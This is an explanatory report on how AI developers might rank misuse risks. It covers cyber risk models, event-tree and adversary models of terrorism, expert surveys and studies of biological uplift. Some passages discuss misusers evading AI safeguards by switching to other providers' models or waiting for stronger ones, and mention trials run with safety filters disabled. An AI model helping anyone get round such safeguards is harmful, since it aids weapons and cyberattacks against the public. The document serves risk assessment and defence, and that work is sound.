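Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to start their estimates from real incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for a particular combination of attacker, target and method. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. It calculates the chance of success from a series of steps, all of which the attacker must complete.

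For each model, the team first estimated the damage without useful AI. They used incident data, government and police reports, and figures from security companies, and a specialist checked the result. More data are available for these inputs than for most of the inputs on biological attacks, but the data are patchy. Attackers rarely publicize their failures, victims often don't disclose attacks, and sources can give very different values for the same statistic.

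The team then estimated how AI would change each factor, using scores on two sets of cybersecurity tasks to measure what an AI system can do. No data connect those scores to real attacks, so this part of the calculation is judgement. Nine specialists supplied the estimates for one model. For the other eight, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

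The team compared the simulated experts with the human specialists on the model that the humans had judged. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, so those models' totals may be systematically too low.

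The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes get in the way of skilled attackers, which is at least possible. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, but this effect comes from the method and isn't evidence about cyberattacks.

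The team also modelled an AI system that could solve every task in both sets, and found significantly higher damage. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that this case is probably closer to what current models can do.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree. The models do not include improvements in defence, and they assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards. The team also favoured kinds of attack that were already common and did not model the most extreme losses separately. The models are therefore little help in judging whether a cyberattack could be as bad as a pandemic.

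### Whether the results can be compared

The biological and cyber models both multiply the number of attackers by their chance of success and the damage they do, but the models differ in several ways that affect how their results compare.

| | GovAI's biological model | SaferAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Epidemics started by one to five people | Nine kinds of attack |
| Unit | Deaths a year | Dollars a year |
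| Central estimate | Median | Mean |
| Number of attempts | Judged | Partly based on incident data |
| Measure of AI ability | Results of trials with people | Scores on computer tasks |

Righetti also converts deaths into dollars, so the difference in units is the easiest to resolve. The difference between medians and means is easier to miss. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulated results, but expected harm is the mean, which a few enormous results can raise far above the median. Righetti's range extends so far above 14,000 that the mean is probably several times higher. Comparing that median directly with the mean from a cyber model would make biology look less dangerous than Righetti's assumptions imply.

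Other differences affect the comparison in the opposite direction. The cyber models may miss much of the damage from rare, very large attacks, and the simulated experts probably underestimated what AI adds. Neither set of models covers its whole domain. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups and describes the result as closer to a lower bound on biological risk. Murray and colleagues say that estimating total cyber risk would take many more models.

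A single team could remove some of these differences by using the same kinds of attacker, level of AI and measure of harm in both domains. It would still have to estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data on this. If they do, a government could produce a better estimate than any AI developer, but outsiders would again be unable to check it.

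## Whether attackers' choices upset a fixed ranking

The event trees in DHS's 2006 assessment included a probability that terrorists would choose each option. Specialists set these probabilities before anyone acted on the results, but attackers can watch what defenders do. If the authorities guard against the top-ranked option, an attacker may choose a lower-ranked one instead, which would make the original probabilities wrong. This problem does not arise with reactors, because reinforcing a valve does not make a pump more likely to fail.

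### The objection to event trees

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, criticizes the DHS assessment for assuming that the probability of terrorists making a given choice did not depend on how much damage it would do. The Council's committee thought this unrealistic because terrorists adapt their means and select targets that are likely to give them the consequences they want.

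Five members of the committee repeated the criticism in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wanted analysts to work out what attackers would do from the attackers' objectives instead of asking specialists how likely each action was. They argued that experts assessing the attacks of September 11, 2001 in advance would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, multiplied these by the number of deaths, and dismissed the risk as insignificant.

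The example is weaker than it sounds because an event tree adds up all its scenarios, so a small figure for one exact plan can be correct even when the total risk is large. A better objection is that specialists who judge how likely a choice is without considering how many people it would kill may rank the options attackers most want too low.

### Letting the attacker choose

The alternative is an intelligent adversary model, which treats the attacker as someone who responds to the defender's choices, not as a random event. The simplest kind is a decision tree. Analysts mark the attacker's decision points and assume that the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. They still assign probabilities to anything the attacker does not control, such as whether the authorities discover the plan.

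In January 2010, Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy at West Point compared this approach with standard probabilistic analysis in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes Parnell's conclusion that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk".

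Three options with invented numbers are enough to produce both effects. Suppose a group will certainly attack once.

| Option | Expected deaths if the group chooses it | Specialists' probability that it does | Expected deaths, choice treated as chance | Expected deaths, group picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 60% | 240 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 30% | 60 | 0 |
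| Total | | | 400 | 1,000 |

If the group chooses by chance, B ranks first. If it picks the most damaging option, A ranks first and the total is two and a half times as high. The event tree's total is an average of the figures in the second column, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If attackers do pick the most damaging option, an event tree with the same estimates can therefore understate the total but cannot overstate it.

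The difference also affects which defence looks best. Suppose the defender can cut the death toll of A from 1,000 to 300 or that of B from 400 to 100. With the specialists' probabilities, protecting against B saves 180 lives on average (60% of 300) and protecting against A saves 70 (10% of 700), so the defender would choose B. But if the group picks whichever option kills the most people, it will choose A, and protecting against B saves nobody. Protecting against A then saves 600 lives rather than 700, because the group switches to B.

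In other models, the defender and the attacker move in turn. Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the Council's review, describes a three-stage model. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and attacks as effectively as possible, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment made available. The worked example has three attacks and several possible defences. The table gives the damage before any response, in arbitrary units, for four of the cases.

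| Defence | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any |
| First | 10 | 5 | 7 | A |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 7 | B |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

Which attack is worst depends on the defence. The first defence halves the damage from B, but the attacker can still do 10 units with A, so the investment has gained nothing before any response. With the second defence, B and C are the most damaging attacks. The defender can prepare a response to both, which reduces the damage from each to 6.5 units, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

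All these models assume that attackers want to maximize the same damage that defenders want to minimize. The Council cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence but acknowledged that other terrorists may have different priorities. It added that if attackers want something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. This is a good reason to use such a model to limit the worst outcome, but a weaker reason to trust its ranking, because an attacker with other aims might never choose the top-ranked option.

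Intelligent adversary models also leave the rest of the event tree in place. Parnell, Smith and Moxley still used probabilities to model attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks. In the example with three options, someone still has to estimate the 1,000, the 400 and the 200, which is as hard as before.

### What attackers know and defenders don't

Gerald Brown, a co-author of that appendix, and the risk consultant Tony Cox took the criticism further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), arguing that a ranking can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they look too unlikely to succeed, and chooses the third. The two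 attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening.

A different attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rated most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right even if the experts had chosen the order at random.

Keeping the ranking secret prevents both outcomes, but Brown and Cox think a fixed ranking can mislead even then, because attackers do their own research. In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Everyone knows at the start that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts either plan's death toll to 200,000.

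If the attacker learns nothing more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should prepare heavily for it. That preparation saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if so, the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working.

- Preparing heavily for B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives.
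- Preparing lightly for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The better defence depends on what the attacker can find out, and the original probabilities don't include that. Brown and Cox therefore advise defenders to list the probabilities attackers might be acting on and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases.

They also consider an attacker who can research both plans and gives up if neither will work. The chance of an attempted attack then falls to 72%, which they describe as the lowest risk to the defender. In their example, this case has the fewest attempts but not the fewest deaths. The chance of a successful attack is also 72%, the same as when the attacker can research only B and higher than the 60% when the attacker can research neither.

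Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical history in which only some attackers are highly trained.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trained attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attacks by either group are about twice as likely to succeed with B as with A. The last row shows A succeeding four times as often as B only because the skilled attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is more dangerous and guard against it. If those defences push attackers towards B, a larger share of each group's attacks will succeed.

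These cases are invented and do not show how often a ranking goes wrong in practice. In one of them, the simple ranking gives the right answer. If the attacker's research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would stay ahead whatever the attacker learned.

### The defence of event trees

Barry Ezell, a US Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a research centre on terrorism at the University of Southern California, defended event trees in a note that DHS commissioned in 2008. They and three co-authors repeated the argument, partly in the same words, in a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*. Brown and Cox were replying to that article.

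In the 2008 note, which DHS filed with its response to the Council, Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that terrorists adapt. They suggest estimating attack probabilities from a baseline of current defences, motives and capabilities, then estimating them again when the defences change. They think specialists find it much easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give a probability for either. An event tree helps by splitting a huge range of possible attacks into parts that people can judge.

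Re-estimating is a good way to keep rankings up to date. It is less helpful to someone choosing between defences, who needs to know beforehand how attackers would respond to each one. Specialists could estimate a new set of probabilities for each defence, but they would then be predicting attackers' decisions, which is what an intelligent adversary model is designed to do.

Intelligent adversary models can't identify an attacker's best option without information that analysts rarely have, though, namely what the attacker wants and what the attacker believes about the odds. Ezell and von Winterfeldt call attack probabilities by far the hardest part of the analysis, because estimating them requires knowledge of terrorists' motives, intentions and capabilities. A decision tree requires much the same knowledge. Analysts who assume that attackers maximize deaths are also guessing at the motive,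 even though the tree includes no probability for it.

Ezell raised two further objections in a letter about Brown and Cox's article. He wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work on a real assessment. In their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both replies are logically sound. But it was still fair of Ezell to question whether the methods would work on a real assessment, and the Council had conceded that each of its three suggested approaches might be inadequate alone.

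DHS also filed the results of a small poll. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had concluded that event trees and related methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and they reported what seven prominent specialists in risk and decision analysis thought of that conclusion. Five agreed. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using probabilistic methods alone and wanted to supplement them with other approaches.

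The poll is weak support for the 2006 assessment. The specialists may not have known that assessment, so they answered about event trees in general, and the people who reported their answers had also written the note under discussion. The result also doesn't contradict the Council, which recommended exploring models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees", so the two sides were closer on the general question of method than their language suggests.

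Later work moved further towards a compromise. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same examples to compare their assumptions and results. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, assume that defenders act rationally but drop the assumption that attackers choose whatever is best for them. Their method instead accounts for the defender's limited knowledge of the attacker.

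Adversarial risk analysis follows a similar idea. Analysts simulate the attacker's decision many times to forecast how likely each choice is, then look for the best defence given that forecast. The method still uses probabilities, but they change with the defence. In the example with three options, the group might choose A in 70% of simulations before the defender protects against it and in 20% afterwards. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) lists uses in counter-terrorism, piracy and cybersecurity, and acknowledges that the method takes considerable computing power.

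### Where blocked misusers would go

Someone blocked by an AI model's safeguards could switch to a different kind of harm, another way of causing the same harm, or another company's model.

Switching to a different kind of harm is probably attackers' least common response, because they usually have a particular aim. A criminal who wants ransom money gains nothing from a pandemic. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has more reason to compare domains, but it would need new skills and equipment to switch.

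Attackers can substitute more easily within a domain than between domains. A forum post, *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, distinguishes "switching", where an adversary drops an option that defenders can counter and develops another, from "escalating", where the adversary modifies the original to defeat the countermeasure. Both are reasons to follow Pannu and colleagues' advice to test for broad capabilities rather than against a list of named pathogens. A safeguard built around a list gives an adversary more room to switch.

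Switching to another company's model can take minutes. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 90% of the people who seek harmful help from its model, and half of those it stops get equally good help elsewhere. The developer would record a 90% fall, but the number of people who get help would fall by only 45%. That gap will differ between domains, because it depends on how good the alternatives are in each. Ranking domains by the risk from the developer's own model could therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much the developer can reduce the risk to the world.

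Some published frameworks address the possibility that attackers will switch to another company's model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its measures may protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

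OpenAI's rule makes sense for a single company, since a safeguard achieves little if people can easily avoid it. But several companies with such a rule could each cite the others' weaker safeguards as a reason to relax their own. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Substitution between domains gets less attention. Neither Anthropic's criteria for choosing risks nor OpenAI's checklist covers whether protecting one domain would increase misuse in another.

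### Where the comparison with terrorism fails

The intelligent adversary models describe someone who studies the defences, compares options and picks the best. But many people who misuse AI are opportunists who ask whichever AI model they already use for help with something they already want to do, and some will give up if it refuses. For this group, a fixed probability based on past misuse may be accurate enough, and safeguards will prevent more harm than the intelligent adversary models would predict.

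State programmes and well-funded groups are closer to the attackers in the models. They can compare several companies' AI models, and they can wait. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough, and so attacks later but succeeds more often. Waiting is especially attractive when AI models improve every few months. A year without serious attempts may mean that no capable attacker is interested, or that one is waiting for more helpful AI models.

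Developers can see how people use their models, an advantage governments lacked in 2006. But this evidence has the same weakness as the invented attack records. Banned accounts show what people with certain skills tried on one company's model, but not how successful skilled people would be if they moved to a domain where most attempts so far have come from amateurs.

Attackers' reactions are also less likely to upset a ranking of domains for testing than a ranking of defences. An attacker can respond to a refusal or a blocked account, but a test changes nothing for the attacker until the developer acts on the result. Once the developer adds safeguards in response to the tests, it has to check whether misuse has moved to another domain. Frequent releases make this easier because the developer can estimate the risks again with each new model, much as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended.

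The further apart the domains are, the less often their order needs revising. If the first domain would stay first under any plausible change in attackers' behaviour, a developer can keep the ranking without modelling attackers. But Righetti's range for biological attacks alone is so wide that few developers could be confident of such a lead.

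## Whether expert judgement can settle the order

A developer that cannot calculate which domain comes first can use expert elicitation, in which an organiser puts the same questions to a group of specialists and combines their answers into probabilities or a ranking. DHS got the probabilities for its 2006 event tree from specialists, and other organisers have asked experts directly how likely different attacks are, or which risks from AI are the most severe.

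### How an elicitation works

Choosing experts to compare domains is difficult because few people know both virology and network security well. If experts rate only their own fields, different people judge each domain, and a field with more pessimistic experts will look more dangerous. If everyone rates every domain, most ratings of each domain come from people outside the field.

The organiser then writes the questions. A good question specifies the event, its size, the place and the period, because "a major attack" could mean ten deaths to one expert and ten thousand to another. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, advise organisers to run a pilot test and to ask experts to explain each number and give a range around it.

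Experts usually answer separately at first so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In the Delphi method, the organiser then shows everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their own. This may be repeated over several rounds to remove disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

Finally, the organiser combines the answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 1%, 2% and 30%. The average is 11% and the median is 2%. The organiser could instead give more weight to experts who have been more accurate in the past. If the first two get 45% of the weight each and the third gets 10%, the weighted average is 4.35%. All three methods are defensible, but the highest result is more than five times the lowest, a gap that could easily change a domain's place in a ranking.

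### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is the best-known attempt to compare weapon types this way. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. The survey had one round, with no feedback. The table shows the respondents' estimates of the chance of at least one attack.

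| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Radiological weapons rank first in every column. Chemical weapons rank above biological ones over five years and below them over ten, but the gaps are so small that this order means little. The median for a chemical attack does not rise when the period doubles.

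Even a clear order would rank the domains only by likelihood. Lugar asked about biological and chemical attacks with "numerous fatalities" and a radiological attack affecting "a major portion of a city", but he did not ask how many people would die. This is one reason radiological weapons can lead this table even though Anthropic leaves them out of its scaling policy.

The experts also disagreed widely. Three thought a major chemical attack within ten years was impossible, and three thought it was certain. Booker and colleagues estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts.

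About 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Some people probably say 50% when they mean that they don't know, and this can distort an average badly. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 50% because they have no idea, the average is 5.9%.

None of these attacks had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, and they judge the experts' predictions poor. One respondent had already called the findings "pessimistic" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). But the absence of attacks is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems. If the four ten-year medians were right and the risks were independent, the chance of no attack in ten years would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 33%. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues combined the experts' answers on nuclear attack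 with the years since then without one, and the average ten-year probability fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but Booker and colleagues found that only 14 of 119 later documents citing it explicitly criticised its method or results. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world. A developer that takes a probability from an expert survey should therefore check the original question.

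### Panels on biological weapons

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used the Delphi method to survey experts about biological weapons. The US government was planning to analyse the risks of some biological research, and the researchers argued that it first had to determine how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and how far people might misuse legitimate research. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Their experts' answers varied widely, even though the survey covered a single domain and the experts could see each other's answers.

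A more recent approach is to ask how a risk would change if AI reached a particular level of ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

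- With no condition attached, 0.3%.
- If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, 1.5%.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, 1.25%.
- If AI did that, but developers made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, 0.4%.

These answers are more useful to a developer than a single probability, because a developer can test whether a model has met a condition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 soon met that condition, by April 2025.

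The experts' answers implied that the risk was now about 1.5%. But the institute questioned another panel later in 2025, and that panel's median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of the event, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a test result may alarm experts less than they said it would.

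None of this ranks biology against other domains. To compare it with cyberattacks, for example, the same people would have to answer similar questions about cyberattacks, using the same measure of harm.

### The 2026 study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey from MIT and Queensland, seems to offer such a comparison. It was a three-round Delphi study, run from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they said they knew about.

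One of the 24 risks combines cyberattacks with weapons, covering malware, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives and all four types of CBRN weapon. On average, the 84 experts who claimed expertise in this category gave it a 21.0% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures against AI risks, and 12% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, which describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion. The uncertainty about the risk itself is much larger.

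A developer cannot work out the order of the domains from the combined figure. The table shows three invented pairs of chances that each combine to 21%, if the two chances are independent.

| Chance of a cyber catastrophe | Chance of a weapons catastrophe | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25% | 21% |
| 11.1% | 11.1% | 21% |
| 1.25% | 20% | 21% |

Cyber would come first in the top row and weapons in the bottom row. Subtracting another panel's biological estimate from the 21% would be meaningless, because Williams and colleagues reported medians for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, while Saeri and colleagues reported averages for a different level of harm. The result would also depend on which estimate was used. The 0.3% a year from Williams and colleagues comes to about 1.5% over five years, which would leave most of the 21% to cyberattacks and other weapons, while their 1.5%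 a year comes to about 7%.

Experts could also rate the whole category even if they knew only part of it. For example, a network security specialist who claimed expertise in the category was giving a view on biological weapons too.

Combining the domains also affects the other result that people are likely to quote. Experts in every field could name the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% included cyberattacks and weapons, more than chose any other risk. Concentration of power was next at 23.5%, followed by disinformation and influence at 22.1%. The combined category attracts votes from people who worry about either domain, and if the organisers had split it, both parts might have ranked below disinformation.

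A separate category, dangerous AI capabilities, scored 21.5% for catastrophe. It covers the abilities themselves, including weapons development and cyber offence, whether the harm comes from misuse or a failure of the AI system. Saeri and colleagues accept that a model helping someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category.

The survey's definition of catastrophe can also make the scores hard to compare, because it treats the worldwide collapse of democracy, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equivalent. An expert on cyberattacks might be thinking mainly of money and an expert on biological weapons mainly of deaths, and the scores would not show the difference.

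Some experts also seem to have added up small losses. One, explaining a rating for false information, treated scams costing more than $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because five such years would cost $100 billion. Anyone who counted ordinary cybercrime this way could give cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe without expecting any single disastrous attack. Biological weapons don't cause comparable everyday losses, so this way of counting would raise the rating for cyberattacks relative to biological weapons.

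Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories hide important differences and that their measures of harm may not be equivalent. They kept the categories broad because experts already had to rate 24 risks in several ways, and finer categories would have made the survey too long. Broad categories were reasonable for comparing misuse with unemployment or environmental damage. But for a developer choosing between biological and cyber tests, the study shows only that many experts think biological and cyber misuse, taken together, deserve serious attention.

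### Whose answers to trust

The choice of experts can change the result as much as the choice of question. Critics of the Lugar survey argued that people who worry about threats are more likely to become security experts, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own panel, since experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

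Panels differ considerably. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. In cybersecurity, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) finds an average difference of 16.6 percentage points between the answers of two human panels. A panel of simulated experts, run on a language model, came within 5 points of one of the human panels. This shows that a model can imitate a panel, but it does not show that the panel's answers were correct.

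One way to choose between panels is to see which has been more accurate. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of the 153-person laboratory trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results were known, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

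| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions.

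The Forecasting Research Institute found, however, that both superforecasters and experts expected AI to match top virologists on the test of laboratory problems years later than it did. Parry and colleagues add that AI's scores on such tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

The superforecasters' advantage in forecasting the laboratory trial may therefore not extend to AI progress, so giving them extra weight because of the trial might not improve forecasts of AI's abilities. Forecasting misuse risk requires both kinds of judgement, because the risk depends on how fast models improve and on how much they help people in practice.

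Forecasters also erred in opposite directions, underestimating how well AI would do on tests and overestimating how well novices using AI would do in a laboratory. An organiser who knew only about the error on the virology test might raise every estimate of AI risk, which would have made the forecasts of the laboratory trial even less accurate.

### Anchoring and secrecy

People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The Delphi method risks anchoring because it shows experts the group's answers before they revise their own. In the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

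Agreement after feedback is therefore hard to interpret. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the laboratory trial and showed them each other's predictions. When 65 of the 77 answered again, their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak fell within a much narrower range. Some had probably learned from the trial, and others may have just moved towards the group. The forecasters received both together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

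Secrecy limits who can take part and what they can say. Lugar did not survey officials then serving in the administration, who were the most likely to have current intelligence. Even access to intelligence may not be enough. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* reports that intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited and ad hoc contact with science advisers. People who know what attackers want may therefore rarely answer the same questions together with people who know what is technically possible.

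Anonymity helps people answer frankly, but it can make the results harder to check. Lugar published the respondents' names without linking them to their answers, and did not release each person's full set of answers. Booker and colleagues therefore could not test whether individual experts were consistent across questions. An organiser can avoid this by publishing each person's full set of answers under a code instead of a name.

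### Why forecasts of attacks are hard to score

The Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts about the virology test within months, because a model took the test. Forecasts of rare attacks can't be checked that quickly. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, this fivefold difference could decide which domain ranks first.

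Ten years without an epidemic would only slightly favour the first expert's forecast. The chance of that outcome is 97% on the first forecast (0.997 to the tenth power) and 86% on the second (0.985 to the tenth power), so it favours the first by 1.13 to 1. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the first by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second by 5 to 1, but by then the ranking would have failed at its purpose.

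Asking more experts gives a more precise estimate of what experts believe on average, but it does not correct a mistaken assumption that they share.

Organisers can score the same people on related questions whose answers can be checked, as Parry and colleagues did. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. This is a modest reason to prefer the lower figure. But predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is very different from predicting how many people will want to cause an epidemic, and the latter accounts for much of the uncertainty in Righetti's model.

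### What elicitation is good for

Elicitation is much more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for deciding who is right. Saeri and colleagues asked for written reasons as well as ratings, which let them separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. They think better evidence could settle who is most exposed to a given risk, but not who should be responsible for it.

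Experts may rank misuse domains differently because they disagree about facts or about values. A trial can help settle a disagreement about whether a novice with a model could complete difficult laboratory work. No test of a model will help if one expert gives more weight to deaths and another to economic losses, so the developer has to choose a weighting and should say which one it chose.

Developers can also use elicitation to estimate how much a test result would matter before they run the test. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that, in a repeat of the laboratory trial, 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Despite this fivefold difference, the median estimate of outbreak risk only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is probably because the forecasters thought other obstacles would remain.

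## How much AI adds to the danger in each domain

The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues estimated how an imagined trial result would change the risk. Researchers have also published real results for several domains, but the kinds of study differ greatly. In biology, the main studies compare volunteers who have an AI model with volunteers who don't. In cybersecurity, testers let a model attack a practice network, and developers report on real attackers who used their models.

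### Biology on paper

Leading models beat specialists on many written biology tests. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on four sets of questions about laboratory research, as well as on the virology questions. The company also ran two longer exercises in which a model had to work through a whole process. The highest-scoring Claude models got about 0.9 on each, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as the level pointing to a need for stronger safeguards.

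Models also help people write better plans. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 25% to 63%, but every participant made critical errors. A marking scheme gives credit for each correct part, so a plan with nine of its ten essential parts correct would score 90% and still not work.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days. They thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

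In the protocol-writing study that CSIS describes, the odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for the internet group. How much more likely the AI group was to succeed depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

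### The laboratory trial

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether this kind of help leads to finished laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The AI group used models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters switched off.

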